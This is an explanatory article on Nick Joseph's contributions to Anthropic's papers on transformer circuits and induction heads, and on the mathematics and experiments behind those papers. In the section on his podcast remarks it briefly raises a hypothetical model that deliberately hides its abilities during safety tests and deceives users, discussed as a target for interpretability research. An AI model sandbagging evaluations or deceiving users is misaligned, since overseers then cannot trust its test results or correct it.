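# Nick Joseph and Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Papers of 2021 and 2022

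## What Nick Joseph contributed to the two papers

Nicholas (Nick) Joseph is a machine-learning engineer who has led pretraining at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models. He co-authored two early Anthropic papers on how such models work inside: *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, and, eleven weeks later, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues. For both papers, he mainly helped build the system Anthropic used to train its models. He also gave feedback on the writing of the 2021 paper and edited the 2022 one. Other co-authors developed the theory, ran the experiments and discovered induction heads, the component for which the papers are best known.

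A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token in a stretch of text. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. Raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results turns the scores into probabilities. The loss measures how poorly the model predicted the token that actually came next. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, in units called nats. The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was one half, and 4.6 nats if it was one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the average loss.

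Both papers study transformers, the kind of neural network used in nearly all large language models. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 96. A standard layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then processes each position separately. The MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard model's parameters.

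A neural network learns its algorithms during training, and mechanistic interpretability tries to recover them, much as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program. Elhage and colleagues began with models that had at most two layers and no MLP layers. In these they found induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Olsson and colleagues then asked whether those heads account for in-context learning, meaning a model's use of earlier text in the same input to predict later text better. A model uses in-context learning when, for example, a prompt gives it three English sentences with their French translations and then a fourth sentence to translate.

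### How to read the credits

Joseph's name has a dagger in both author lists, which marks him as a "Core Infrastructure Contributor". He is fifth of 25 authors in 2021 and fourth of 26 in 2022. The names are grouped by category, and people marked as core research or core infrastructure contributors come first. Most of the remaining staff follow in alphabetical order, from Amanda Askell to Kamal Ndousse, then comes a second alphabetical group from Dario Amodei to Sam McCandlish, and Chris Olah is last. Joseph's place near the front is therefore not further evidence of his contribution, though in many sciences it would suggest a large share of the research.

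The contribution statements at the end of each paper are much more useful. They divide the work like this:

| Work | Elhage and colleagues, 2021 | Olsson and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and research | Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson, Neel Nanda and Chris Olah | Olsson for the bulk of it, with Olah as mentor |
| Founding discovery | Olah: induction heads | Olah: a bump in the training loss, and its link to in-context learning |
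| Small attention-only models | Elhage | Elhage |
| Garcon, software for inspecting models | Elhage, with help from Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Olah | Elhage |
| Training infrastructure | Led by Brown, McCandlish and Jared Kaplan; core contributors **Joseph**, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann | The same |
| Computing cluster | Henighan and Nova DasSarma | The same |
| Writing | Olah drafted; **Joseph** among those who gave feedback | Olsson, Olah and Elhage drafted; **Joseph** "contributed significant editing" |

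Elhage and colleagues warn that they cannot disentangle every contribution to the theory, so they give examples. Elhage found signs that some neurons clear out information that other parts of the network have stored. Olsson characterised dozens of neurons and attention heads, Nanda worked on how heads combine, and Olah laid the foundations. They then single out the insights of Kaplan, McCandlish, Andy Jones and Dario Amodei as especially important. Joseph is in neither group, which is significant in a list this detailed. He may have been one of the unnamed colleagues who also offered insights, but this evidence does not support calling him an originator of the framework.

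The credit for training is almost word for word the same in both papers, which suggests it covers a system Anthropic built once for all its work, rather than work specific to either paper. Elhage and four others are listed after the three leaders and three core contributors as having "also contributed", and most of Anthropic's technical staff helped in some way. The example models in the 2021 paper are small ones that Elhage made. The large models trained with the shared system appear only as the subject of earlier experiments that informed the framework.

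Neither statement specifies which parts of the training system Joseph wrote or which models he trained, and the phrase "core contributors" does not separate his share from Henighan's or Mann's. Joseph gave a little more detail in a May 2024 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He recalled that Anthropic had no code at the beginning, that everyone was building infrastructure to train models, and that he found his comparative advantage was making the models run efficiently. When he first joined, he was working on a method of spreading a language model's training across many GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. Brown, who had done this for GPT-3, scheduled an eight-hour meeting in which Joseph watched him code. They were in different time zones, so Joseph continued alone while Brown was off work, and they met again the next day. Joseph was recalling events from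 about three years earlier and named neither the method nor any model, but his account fits the credit well.

His part in the writing seems to have grown. In the 2021 paper, he is one of three people named among the "many members of Anthropic" who gave feedback. In the 2022 paper, his editing has its own sentence, between the credits for drafting the text and a general line about everyone else's miscellaneous contributions. There is no record of what he changed.

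### What the training system made possible

Interpretability researchers need a model's parameters and the intermediate values it computes as it runs, as well as its answers. To study how a mechanism develops, they also need copies of the model saved partway through training. A company that trains its own models can supply all of these. In both papers, the credit for training begins with an acknowledgment that the interpretability research depends on access to models, including large ones.

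The 2022 paper shows the extent of that dependence. Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, most of them small, with one to six layers. Six "full-scale" models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, with 42 million, 200 million, 810 million and 2.7 billion parameters in between. These six came from a set that Amanda Askell and colleagues had described in other Anthropic work, so they served more than one project.

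The snapshots saved during training were as important to this study as the finished models. Anthropic saved a snapshot of each full-scale model every time the number of training steps doubled, from step 32 to step 131,072, and then one or two more at the end. There were 14 snapshots of the largest model and 15 of each of the others, for a total of 89.

The saving schedule, which presumably nobody chose with induction heads in mind, also limited what the researchers could see. In-context learning appears abruptly when a model has been trained on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the four smaller full-scale models, step 2,048 falls at 2.15 billion tokens and step 4,096 at about 4.3 billion, so only one snapshot falls inside that window. The small models have dozens in the corresponding period, because Anthropic saved them every 50 steps, 200 times each. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that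 they can therefore judge the shape of the large models' curves less confidently.

The researchers trained all models on a given dataset with the same examples in the same order, and never repeated data within a run, which makes it easier to compare models of different sizes. Their most compute-intensive measurement was a series of more than 50,000 trials in which they removed a single attention head and recorded the change in loss. They could split this work into many small jobs, each for one GPU, and often run them on spare capacity. Even so, they ran the trials only on the small models.

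Outsiders could do some of this work without Anthropic's system. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, contributed a comment to the 2022 paper reporting probable induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two families of publicly available models. Finished models are enough for finding the heads, but Olsson and colleagues needed intermediate snapshots to watch them form in models of six sizes. The training team's contribution would have been hardest to replace for that part of the work.

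### Joseph's career and his remarks on interpretability

Joseph came to language models from robotics. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had worked on computer vision at Vicarious, an AI company, where he spent years on locating objects so that a robot could pick them up and drop them in a box. OpenAI then hired him for its safety team, on his third attempt, and he worked there for about eight months, mostly on models that write code. He found this "shockingly easy" compared with robotics, because a model with enough computing power and enough code to train on could program. When the team's leads left, most of them to start Anthropic, he followed. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, introduces him as one of the cofounders, but Joseph says he "went to join Anthropic".

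There he spent a while making training faster, which has the same effect as buying more computing power. He then took over the pretraining team when it had five people, and by the time of the interview he managed more than 40. He still led the team in the autumn of 2025, when the host of *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws* (2025), a video interview from the start-up investor Y Combinator, introduced him as head of pretraining.

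Joseph thinks people undervalue the kind of infrastructure work for which he is credited with a dagger. In the example he gave Wiblin, someone has an idea for a new model architecture in an hour, spends a week implementing it, and then needs a few days for the analysis. Research has nonetheless had more prestige. He added that tools affect which questions researchers study, since they drift away from areas where experiments are slow and painful to run. He was recruiting engineers at the time, so he had an interest in saying this. But Elhage and colleagues support his point about tools, describing Garcon as the crucial piece of software behind their analysis.

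Joseph said little about interpretability in his conversation with Wiblin, which lasted nearly two and a half hours. He named neither paper and did not mention induction heads. When Wiblin asked which lines of safety research he was most pleased to have helped Anthropic pursue, Joseph began with interpretability but disclaimed credit for it, saying "this is not my doing; this is all the interpretability team". He described the work's progress from single-layer toy models, when the company began, to models that people use. By 2024 the team could pick out a feature, an internal pattern that corresponds to a concept, for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it Claude talked more about the bridge. The causal effect impressed him because a change that alters the model's behaviour gives more certainty that the researchers have found something real. He preferred a feature that responds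 to errors or vulnerabilities in code, which researchers can adjust so that the model writes the code correctly. He doubted that any of this could solve major safety problems directly, saying "Probably not yet."

He returned to interpretability in passing. Researchers use it, he said, to look for the reasons behind a behaviour in the model's weights, whereas they use influence functions to look for them in the training data. When Wiblin asked how Anthropic would cope with a model that deliberately hid its abilities during safety tests, Joseph named interpretability as one of several hopes. He said researchers might find a circuit for deceiving the user by examining the weights, without running the model. Elhage and colleagues had read mechanisms from weights in this way in 2021, in networks of at most two layers.

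## Working out what a small transformer computes from its weights

A single weight in a transformer means little by itself, because it multiplies numbers that other weights have already mixed together. Elhage and colleagues addressed this by rewriting the network as an equivalent set of tables that link tokens to tokens. This needs only matrix algebra, but it fully works only for models far simpler than the ones people use.

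### A model that mostly adds

The researchers' small attention-only models typically had 12 heads per layer, a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a context window of 2,048 tokens. They left out MLP layers partly because they had made much less progress in understanding them. Leaving them out also makes the algebra possible, because an MLP layer applies a nonlinear function between its matrices, which prevents them from being multiplied into a single matrix.

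The model first looks up each token's embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers in a model with 12 heads of 64 dimensions each. At each position, every attention head then computes another 768 numbers and adds them to a running total called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Heads in the same layer all start from the same total and do not affect one another, so the layer's output is the sum of their outputs. Programmers usually write this sum as one large matrix multiplication, which runs faster but makes the sum harder to see. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the total at each position into one logit for every token in the vocabulary.

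Real transformers also normalise the residual stream before each layer uses it. Most of that operation can be folded into the neighbouring weights, except for a scale factor that varies with the text. This factor makes it hard to compare the sizes of effects that pass through different layers.

### Splitting a head into two circuits

An attention head takes a weighted average over the current and earlier positions and transforms the result. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, its output is

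h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x

Here x is the residual stream, with one vector for each position. A is the attention pattern, a table whose entry A_ij is the share of position i's attention that goes to position j. Each row adds up to 1, and the entries for positions after i are 0. W_V compresses a vector from 768 numbers to 64, and W_O expands it again. The symbol ⊗ (a tensor product) means that A mixes information across positions while W_O W_V transforms the vector at each position separately. At position i, the result is W_O W_V (A_i1 x_1 + A_i2 x_2 + … + A_ii x_i).

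The attention pattern comes from two other matrices:

A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

W_Q turns the vector at the current position into a query, and W_K turns the vector at each available position into a key. The superscript T marks a transpose, which lets the multiplication produce a dot product between each query and each key, called the attention score. The softmax applied to these scores is the same operation that turns logits into probabilities.

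W_Q and W_K always appear multiplied together, as do W_O and W_V, so a head has two parts. The QK circuit, W_Qᵀ W_K, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, W_O W_V, determines how an attended token affects the output. If two later positions attend equally to the same token, they receive the same vector from it.

### Multiplying out the paths

A one-layer model is a product of three stages: embed the tokens, add the heads' outputs, unembed the total. If W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U the unembedding matrix, multiplying out the brackets turns this product into a sum:

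T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E)

T is the map from input tokens to logits, Id means that information stays at its own position, and Σ_h adds up the heads. Each term is a path from an input token to a logit. The direct path skips the attention layer, and every other path goes through one head. The matrix in brackets has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry gives the effect that attending to one token has on the logit of another. The QK circuit can be surrounded with embeddings in the same way, and the result, W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E, is a table of how strongly each token attends to every other token.

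The remaining obstacle is that A depends on the text. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of the model. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second reuses those patterns instead of computing new ones. With the patterns fixed, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens, so the contributions of the paths add together and a researcher can study each path separately.

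The number of paths grows quickly with depth. A model with two layers of 12 heads has 13 × 13 = 169 paths: the direct path, 24 through a single head, and 144 through a head in each layer. Elhage and colleagues tested whether those 144 mattered in their two-layer model by removing their combined effect while holding the attention patterns fixed. The loss changed little, so they set these paths aside, though they suspected that such paths matter more in larger models.

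Dong and colleagues had already derived the same sum of paths in a study of what attention networks can express. Elhage and colleagues describe their own contribution as using such observations for reverse engineering.

### What models with no layers and one layer learn

A transformer with no attention layers reduces to W_U W_E. Its predictions depend only on the current token, so at best it can learn which token tends to follow which. This direct path is also present in every larger transformer, where it often accounts for pairs that can't be predicted from general rules of grammar, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

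One attention layer adds what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token and the current one together change the probability of the next. For instance, if "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token is "K", one head raises the logit of "nes", the next part of "Knesset". Researchers can find such patterns by looking for large entries in the two tables.

The tables also explain a kind of mistake that would be puzzling from the model's outputs alone. Suppose one head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit makes an attended "keep" raise the logits of "mind" and "bay". Because the OV circuit has no access to the attending token, the head must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head cannot avoid this error, though another path through the model could cancel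 it. Elhage and colleagues saw many such errors in the expanded weights but did not measure how much they increased the loss.

Most heads in the one-layer model use much of their capacity for copying: attending to a token makes the same token more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to count the copying heads. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or flips, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. In an expanded OV table, a positive eigenvalue roughly corresponds to a group of tokens that raise one another's logits. A random matrix, by comparison, has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copy, which matches what the researchers saw when they read the tables directly.

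Skip-trigrams don't fully describe a one-layer model. A head's attention adds up to 1, so the more one token gets, the less is left for the others. A head could attend strongly to some keyword of a programming language and write nothing, which would suppress all its other skip-trigrams in any text containing that keyword. No single entry in the tables would show this. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on other tokens in a footnote, but then treat the skip-trigrams as something one can "simply read off".

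### How two layers make an induction head

A second layer lets heads use the output of earlier heads. That output can alter a later head's queries, keys or values, and Elhage and colleagues call these cases Q-, K- and V-composition. Induction heads depend on K-composition.

The mechanism needs two heads. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends one position back and writes what it finds into the residual stream, so that each position now carries information about the token before it. In the second layer, the induction head builds its keys from that information. Its score for attending from position i to position j then includes the term

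t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV′ W_E) t_(j−1)

where t_i and t_(j−1) stand for the tokens at those positions, W_QK is the induction head's QK circuit and W_OV′ is the previous-token head's OV circuit. If the matrix in brackets gives high scores to identical tokens, the induction head attends to whatever came after an earlier occurrence of the current token. Its OV circuit then copies what it finds there.

An invented example with simple numbers, not taken from the paper, shows the arithmetic. The vocabulary is A, B, C and D, the text so far is A B C A, and the model must predict the next token. The query at the last position is A. A key that matches it scores 5, and any other key scores 0.

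| Position | Token | Previous token, held in the key | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The attention to B is *e*⁵ / (*e*⁵ + 3), or about 0.98. If the head copies with a strength of 4, it adds 4 × 0.98 = 3.92 to B's logit. With the other three logits at zero, the probability of B rises from 0.25 to *e*^3.92 / (*e*^3.92 + 3), which is about 0.94. If B does come next, the loss falls from 1.39 nats to 0.06. (The head also copies tiny amounts of A and C, but these do not change the result to two decimal places.)

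Without the previous-token head, each key would hold its own token, so the query A would match positions 1 and 4, and the same calculation would give A a probability of about 0.95 and B only 0.02.

Elhage and colleagues tested their account on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. Knowing which tokens usually go together doesn't help with such text, yet the induction heads still attended to the right places. This established what the heads do but not how, so the researchers went back to the weights. In every induction head, the matching matrix and the copying matrix both had strongly positive eigenvalues, as the proposed mechanism requires.

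There is also a theoretical reason to expect one-layer and two-layer transformers to differ. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) considers a text of many pairs, each ending in a 0 or a 1, with a question mark after the last pair. One pair begins with a question mark, and the model has to output the digit that follows it. In a single layer, each digit's key and value are the same wherever the earlier question mark stands, so the information about all the digits has to fit into a few averages that do not depend on which digit the task requires. This means that the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of precision must grow in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, the number of heads and the dimension can stay constant, while the precision grows only with the logarithm of the length. *What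 One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer result to heads that match any fixed number of preceding tokens.

The theorem does not explain the 2021 results by itself. Twelve heads times 768 dimensions is 9,216 even before counting precision, well above the 2,048 tokens those models could read, so the bound does not rule out a one-layer solution at that size. The training experiments that Sanford and colleagues cite are more relevant. In those experiments, Bietti and colleagues had trouble getting one-layer transformers to learn a version of the task but succeeded with two layers.

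### A software bug and a stricter test

To find out which heads work together, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the relevant matrices of an earlier and a later head and measured the size of the product relative to the sizes of its factors. They measured size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The resulting diagram showed only K-composition, and only between one first-layer head and a few second-layer heads.

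Part of that simplicity came from a bug, which the team later described in a correction. To save time, their software moved a matrix from one end of the product to the other. This is safe when calculating eigenvalues, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For example, if P has a single 1 in its top right corner and Q a single 1 in its top left, with zeros elsewhere, then PQ is all zeros while QP has a norm of 1. The faulty measure happened to respond strongly to the kind of matching that induction heads do and filtered out most other interactions.

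The corrected diagram still shows K-composition with the previous-token head. It also shows that two of the induction heads draw on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. The bug affected only that diagram, but it slightly weakens the eigenvalue evidence. Elhage and colleagues had argued that picking heads for strong composition would not by itself favour heads that match identical tokens, but the measure they had computed was already tuned to induction.

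The blog post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* measures how much the extra interactions matter in a different two-layer, attention-only model, on tokens where induction tends to help. The model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the researchers replaced the output of the two induction heads with output from an unrelated text. They then fed the unrelated text only into the paths that the simple account treats as irrelevant. If the account were complete, the loss would have stayed at 0.160, but the account recovered only 35% of the difference between the two losses.

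The weakest part was the assumption that queries depend only on the current token's embedding. Tested separately, it recovered 51%, compared with 79% for the assumption about keys and 90% for the one about values. The researchers did better when they let queries and keys use the last three positions and allowed for first-layer heads that attend to other copies of the current token. One version of this account recovered 86%, and a less specific one 91%. The two-head mechanism is therefore best understood as the core of what these heads do. Elhage and colleagues had called it the minimal way to build an induction head and noted that some heads match further back.

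### The limits of reading weights

Even in a one-layer model, a single expanded OV matrix has about 2.5 billion entries if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Elhage and colleagues could calculate its eigenvalues with little computation, because the head passes everything through 64 dimensions and a 64 × 64 matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues. Understanding all the entries is harder, and they compare their understanding of the model to understanding a large database, whose contents one can look up but not keep in mind.

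The summary statistic used by Elhage and colleagues can also mislead. In a made-up vocabulary of two tokens, suppose the first lowers its own logit by 1 and the other's by 3, while the second raises its own by 4 and the first's by 2. Both eigenvalues of this matrix are positive (1 and 2), even though the first token lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues knew of such cases and treated positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, but not proof.

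Looking for the largest entries has a similar weakness, because a large entry may have no useful function, and finding out requires measuring its effect on real text. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a later note on the same website, describes a one-layer model whose 2.9 million parameters expand into roughly 331 million token-level and feature-level weights. On the direct path, the largest weight from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows it in the training data. Weights like this seem to be a by-product of forcing so many connections through a residual stream of only 256 dimensions, and other paths usually outweigh them. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights increased the loss by only 0.01 nats.

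The most serious gap in the 2021 work is that it leaves out MLP layers. These layers hold most of a standard model's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so Elhage and colleagues estimated that their method could account for less than a third of such a model. Part of the algebra still works in a one-layer model, where one can multiply out the paths into an MLP neuron and from it to the logits. But this helps only if the neuron has an intelligible role, and Elhage and colleagues had found few that did.

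A recent experiment shows that attention heads remain readable in models that also have MLP layers. For *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained three small character-level transformers, one each on Python code, romanised Japanese and English. Kundu removed their embeddings and unembeddings so that nobody could run them on text, then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to identify the copying heads and the training language from the remaining weights. Without any hint about method, Claude calculated each head's QK and OV products and looked for K-composition. In all 15 runs it named the head that Kundu had identified as an induction head by running the full model, though for the Python and English models it also named weaker heads. It never found the Python model's strongest previous-token head, because it assumed that such heads occur only in the first layer. It also answered in all 15 runs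 that the training language was English.

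## Testing whether induction heads produce in-context learning

Elhage and colleagues had found induction heads in two-layer models without MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues went further, proposing that in large transformers these heads "might constitute the mechanism" behind more than half of all in-context learning.

They hypothesized that induction heads in large models can complete approximate patterns as well as copy literally. Suppose a text contains A\* followed by B\*, and the model then reaches A, which resembles A\*. An induction head could match A to A\* and predict B, which resembles B\*. If A and A\* are the same word in two languages, a head like this could help to translate.

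It is easy to show that induction heads do some in-context learning. An induction head looks for similar cases earlier in the text and copies what came next. Longer text gives it more cases to copy from, so it should help the model predict later tokens. The experiments matter mainly as tests of the claim that induction heads do most in-context learning.

### Measuring the heads and the learning

Reading a head's function from its weights is much harder in models with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the tokens that came after earlier occurrences of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the logit of whichever token it attends to (copying).

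To score prefix matching, the researchers generated 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times, and measured the average share of attention that a head gave to the correct earlier tokens. The copying score compares how much a head raises the logit of the attended token with how much it raises those of the other tokens in the sequence, on a scale from −1 to 1. In small attention-only models, both scores correlate well with measures calculated from the weights.

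A definition based on behaviour can include heads that work by different mechanisms. In GPT-2, the researchers saw evidence of a second mechanism, in which an earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their positions. The induction head then moves each position forward by one. Anthropic's models could not use this mechanism, because they add no positional information to the residual stream.

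The researchers measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over 10,000 texts. If the loss is 3.0 nats at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, the score is −0.4. A model that learns from context therefore has a negative score, but the paper's text usually omits the minus sign, so this would be 0.4 nats of in-context learning. On geometric average, such a model gives the correct token about 1.5 times (*e*^0.4) as much probability at token 500 as at token 50.

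Many researchers instead use "in-context learning" to mean success on a task after a few examples in the prompt, as with the French translations mentioned earlier. Olsson and colleagues preferred to measure loss because it covers everything a model gains from context and does not depend on which tasks someone chooses to test. They acknowledged that loss cannot isolate particular abilities, but expected it to correlate with success on tasks on average. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, later found that the two measures capture different phenomena and suggested calling the 2022 score "token-loss difference" to avoid confusion.

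### An abrupt change early in training

The researchers followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning starts below 0.15 nats, rises abruptly to about 0.4, and then stays there. Induction heads form during this rise. They never form in one-layer models, and in-context learning never improves much in those models. Olsson and colleagues call the transition a phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

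The paper's main text puts the phase change at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, but its description of the small models puts theirs at about 1 to 3 billion. Neither range holds for transformers in general. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that batch size and context length predict when induction heads form, and that model size does not.

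The phase change also produces a visible bump in the training loss. This is surprising, because the loss averages over so many tokens that most new abilities, such as arithmetic, would barely affect it. Before the bump, a model's predictions largely stop improving around the 50th token of a text, but afterwards they keep improving well beyond it.

The researchers compared the model's predictions for the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after the transition. Most of the differences involved repetition. The model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" when "Mrs Potter" first appears, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would cause both the improvement and the mistake. The passage is only an illustration, but a general improvement in the model would not explain the mistake.

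Olsson and colleagues also considered whether the training schedule could have caused the phase change. They reduced weight decay, which keeps weights small, at about 5 billion tokens, after the phase change in the small models. The learning rate is harder to rule out because it rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the phase change's range of 1 to 3 billion tokens. However, they write in the main text that the phase change does not appear to correspond to this warm-up.

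The agreement across the 34 models is also weaker evidence than 34 fully independent tests would provide. Anthropic trained each model only once, and the models were trained on the same text in the same order. The researchers did repeat the small-model experiments on a dataset containing only internet books, and the phase change developed in the same way.

More than 75% of the final in-context learning forms during the phase change, when induction heads also form. Induction heads could account for about that much of it. Alternatively, the model may be learning to combine heads in different layers at that point, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that improve in-context learning. To separate these explanations, the researchers had to intervene on the models.

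### Letting a single layer form the mechanism

An induction head normally needs an earlier layer because its keys have to carry information about the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues built models that supply this information directly, using what they call smeared keys:

new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here k_j is the key at position j, and α is a number that each head learns during training. The function σ turns α into a weight between 0 and 1. When the weight is 1, the head uses ordinary keys. When it is 0, each position has the key of the token before it, so a query for A matches the position just after an earlier A. The head can then find the right token without help from a previous-token head. (The first token has nothing before it and keeps its own key.)

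If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and models with more layers might do so earlier. If induction heads are only one of several major sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

The results matched the first prediction. In-context learning formed in the one-layer model with smeared keys, but not in an otherwise identical model with ordinary keys. In the two-layer models, it formed earlier with smeared keys than with ordinary ones. Both models used the same learning-rate schedule, so the warm-up alone cannot determine when the change happens.

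The one-layer result also counts against the idea that the improvement requires a general ability to combine layers. However, smeared keys could help with any pattern that depends on two neighbouring tokens, so the experiment does not isolate induction perfectly. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning, and accept that larger models may have other mechanisms. They report smeared-key results only for models with one and two layers, and consider the experiment weak evidence about large models.

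### Removing one head at a time

The strongest evidence comes from ablation, which means removing a component and measuring what changes. In the small models, the researchers set the output of one head at a time to zero and held the attention patterns fixed, as in the 2021 work. They ran more than 50,000 trials across different heads and stages of training.

Because the attention patterns stay fixed, removing a previous-token head does not stop an induction head from attending to the right place. The test therefore measures what the induction head adds to the output, but not how the previous-token head helps it attend to the right place.

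Induction heads produced almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Ablation is especially informative in these models because the contributions of the paths add together, apart from a rescaling. The direct path does not depend on the context, so any in-context learning has to come from the attention heads.

Removing most of the other heads increased the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can predict some tokens either from its general knowledge or from the context. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, the context becomes useful for more tokens and the gap between early and late predictions widens, so the score can rise even when the model gets worse.

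The researchers also checked whether removing a head undid the phase change. They recorded how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens shifted during the phase change, then compared this with how it shifted when they removed each head. Removing induction heads shifted the losses in the opposite direction to the phase change, as one would expect if the heads had caused it.

The researchers found two exceptions they could not explain. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing one head that was not an induction head also looked like reversing the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on in-context learning from removing the others.

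All ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, because in-context learning can depend on interactions between heads and neurons. Removing a head might disrupt neurons even if the head played no meaningful role in what they do. Or a neuron might use two heads but need only one, so removing either head alone would make that head look unimportant. Olsson and colleagues therefore regard the ablations as only suggestive evidence about the main mechanism of in-context learning in small models with MLP layers.

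They ran no ablations on the six full-scale models. The compute needed to test every head grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, because a larger model has more heads and each test takes longer. The largest of these models has 1,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, so testing it would take about 10,000 times as much compute.

### Heads that also translate and match patterns

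For the large models, the researchers looked for individual heads that meet the definition of an induction head but also do something more sophisticated. They present three from the model with 13 billion parameters:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The translation head works on text that gives the same sentence in English, French and German. As the model produces one version, the head attends to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next, so its attention jumps around where the word order differs. The head does not always directly raise the logit of the correct translation, and the researchers guess that later layers process its output further. Its low copying score makes it a less clear example of an induction head than the other two.

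"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tests the pattern-matching head on invented lists in which each line contains two words and a number. The number is 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, and 3 for a colour and a fruit. To predict the number for a new line, the head has to find an earlier line of the same type. At "January bird", it attends mainly to "April fish" and not to "gray bird", even though "gray bird" shares a word with it. Across a range of similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention went to the correct positions. If it had spread its attention evenly across the earlier lines, about 25% would have gone to the correct positions, because there are four types.

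Olsson and colleagues call these examples anecdotal. The examples make the broader hypothesis plausible, since a head that copies random tokens can evidently do more than that. But the researchers chose the heads for their interesting behaviour, and three heads cannot show how much of the model's in-context learning comes from induction heads as a whole.

### How far the evidence reaches large models

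Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence. This is their overall assessment, based on the strongest argument in each case:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

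The "medium" in the bottom right corner seems generous. It rests mostly on timing, and the large models have few snapshots near the phase change, so two events are more likely to seem simultaneous.

The researchers also argue from the continuity between small and large models. Models of every size with more than one layer form induction heads, improve at in-context learning by a similar amount and show similar changes in their predictions. If large models used a different mechanism, one might expect to see some sign of the switch.

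They do report some differences between small and large models in their appendix. In small attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer, but in the models with 24 and 40 layers, most form in the first half of the layers. Full-scale models with more than 16 layers also have a few heads that find the right earlier token and then lower its logit. These differences make it riskier to infer what large models do from small ones, though they don't refute the hypothesis.

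The rival explanation is also more plausible in large models, because they have enough heads to cooperate in ways that the heads of a small model cannot. If these other forms of cooperation emerge at the same time as induction heads, during the phase change, they could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative. The smeared-key experiment shows that a tiny model can do without such cooperation, but a model with 40 layers might still rely on it.

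After the phase change, the in-context learning score is about 0.4 nats for almost every model, whether it has two layers or 13 billion parameters, and further training hardly changes it. This is puzzling because one would expect a larger model to learn more from its context. The researchers tried comparing the last token of an 8,192-token context with various earlier positions, but the differences between models remained small.

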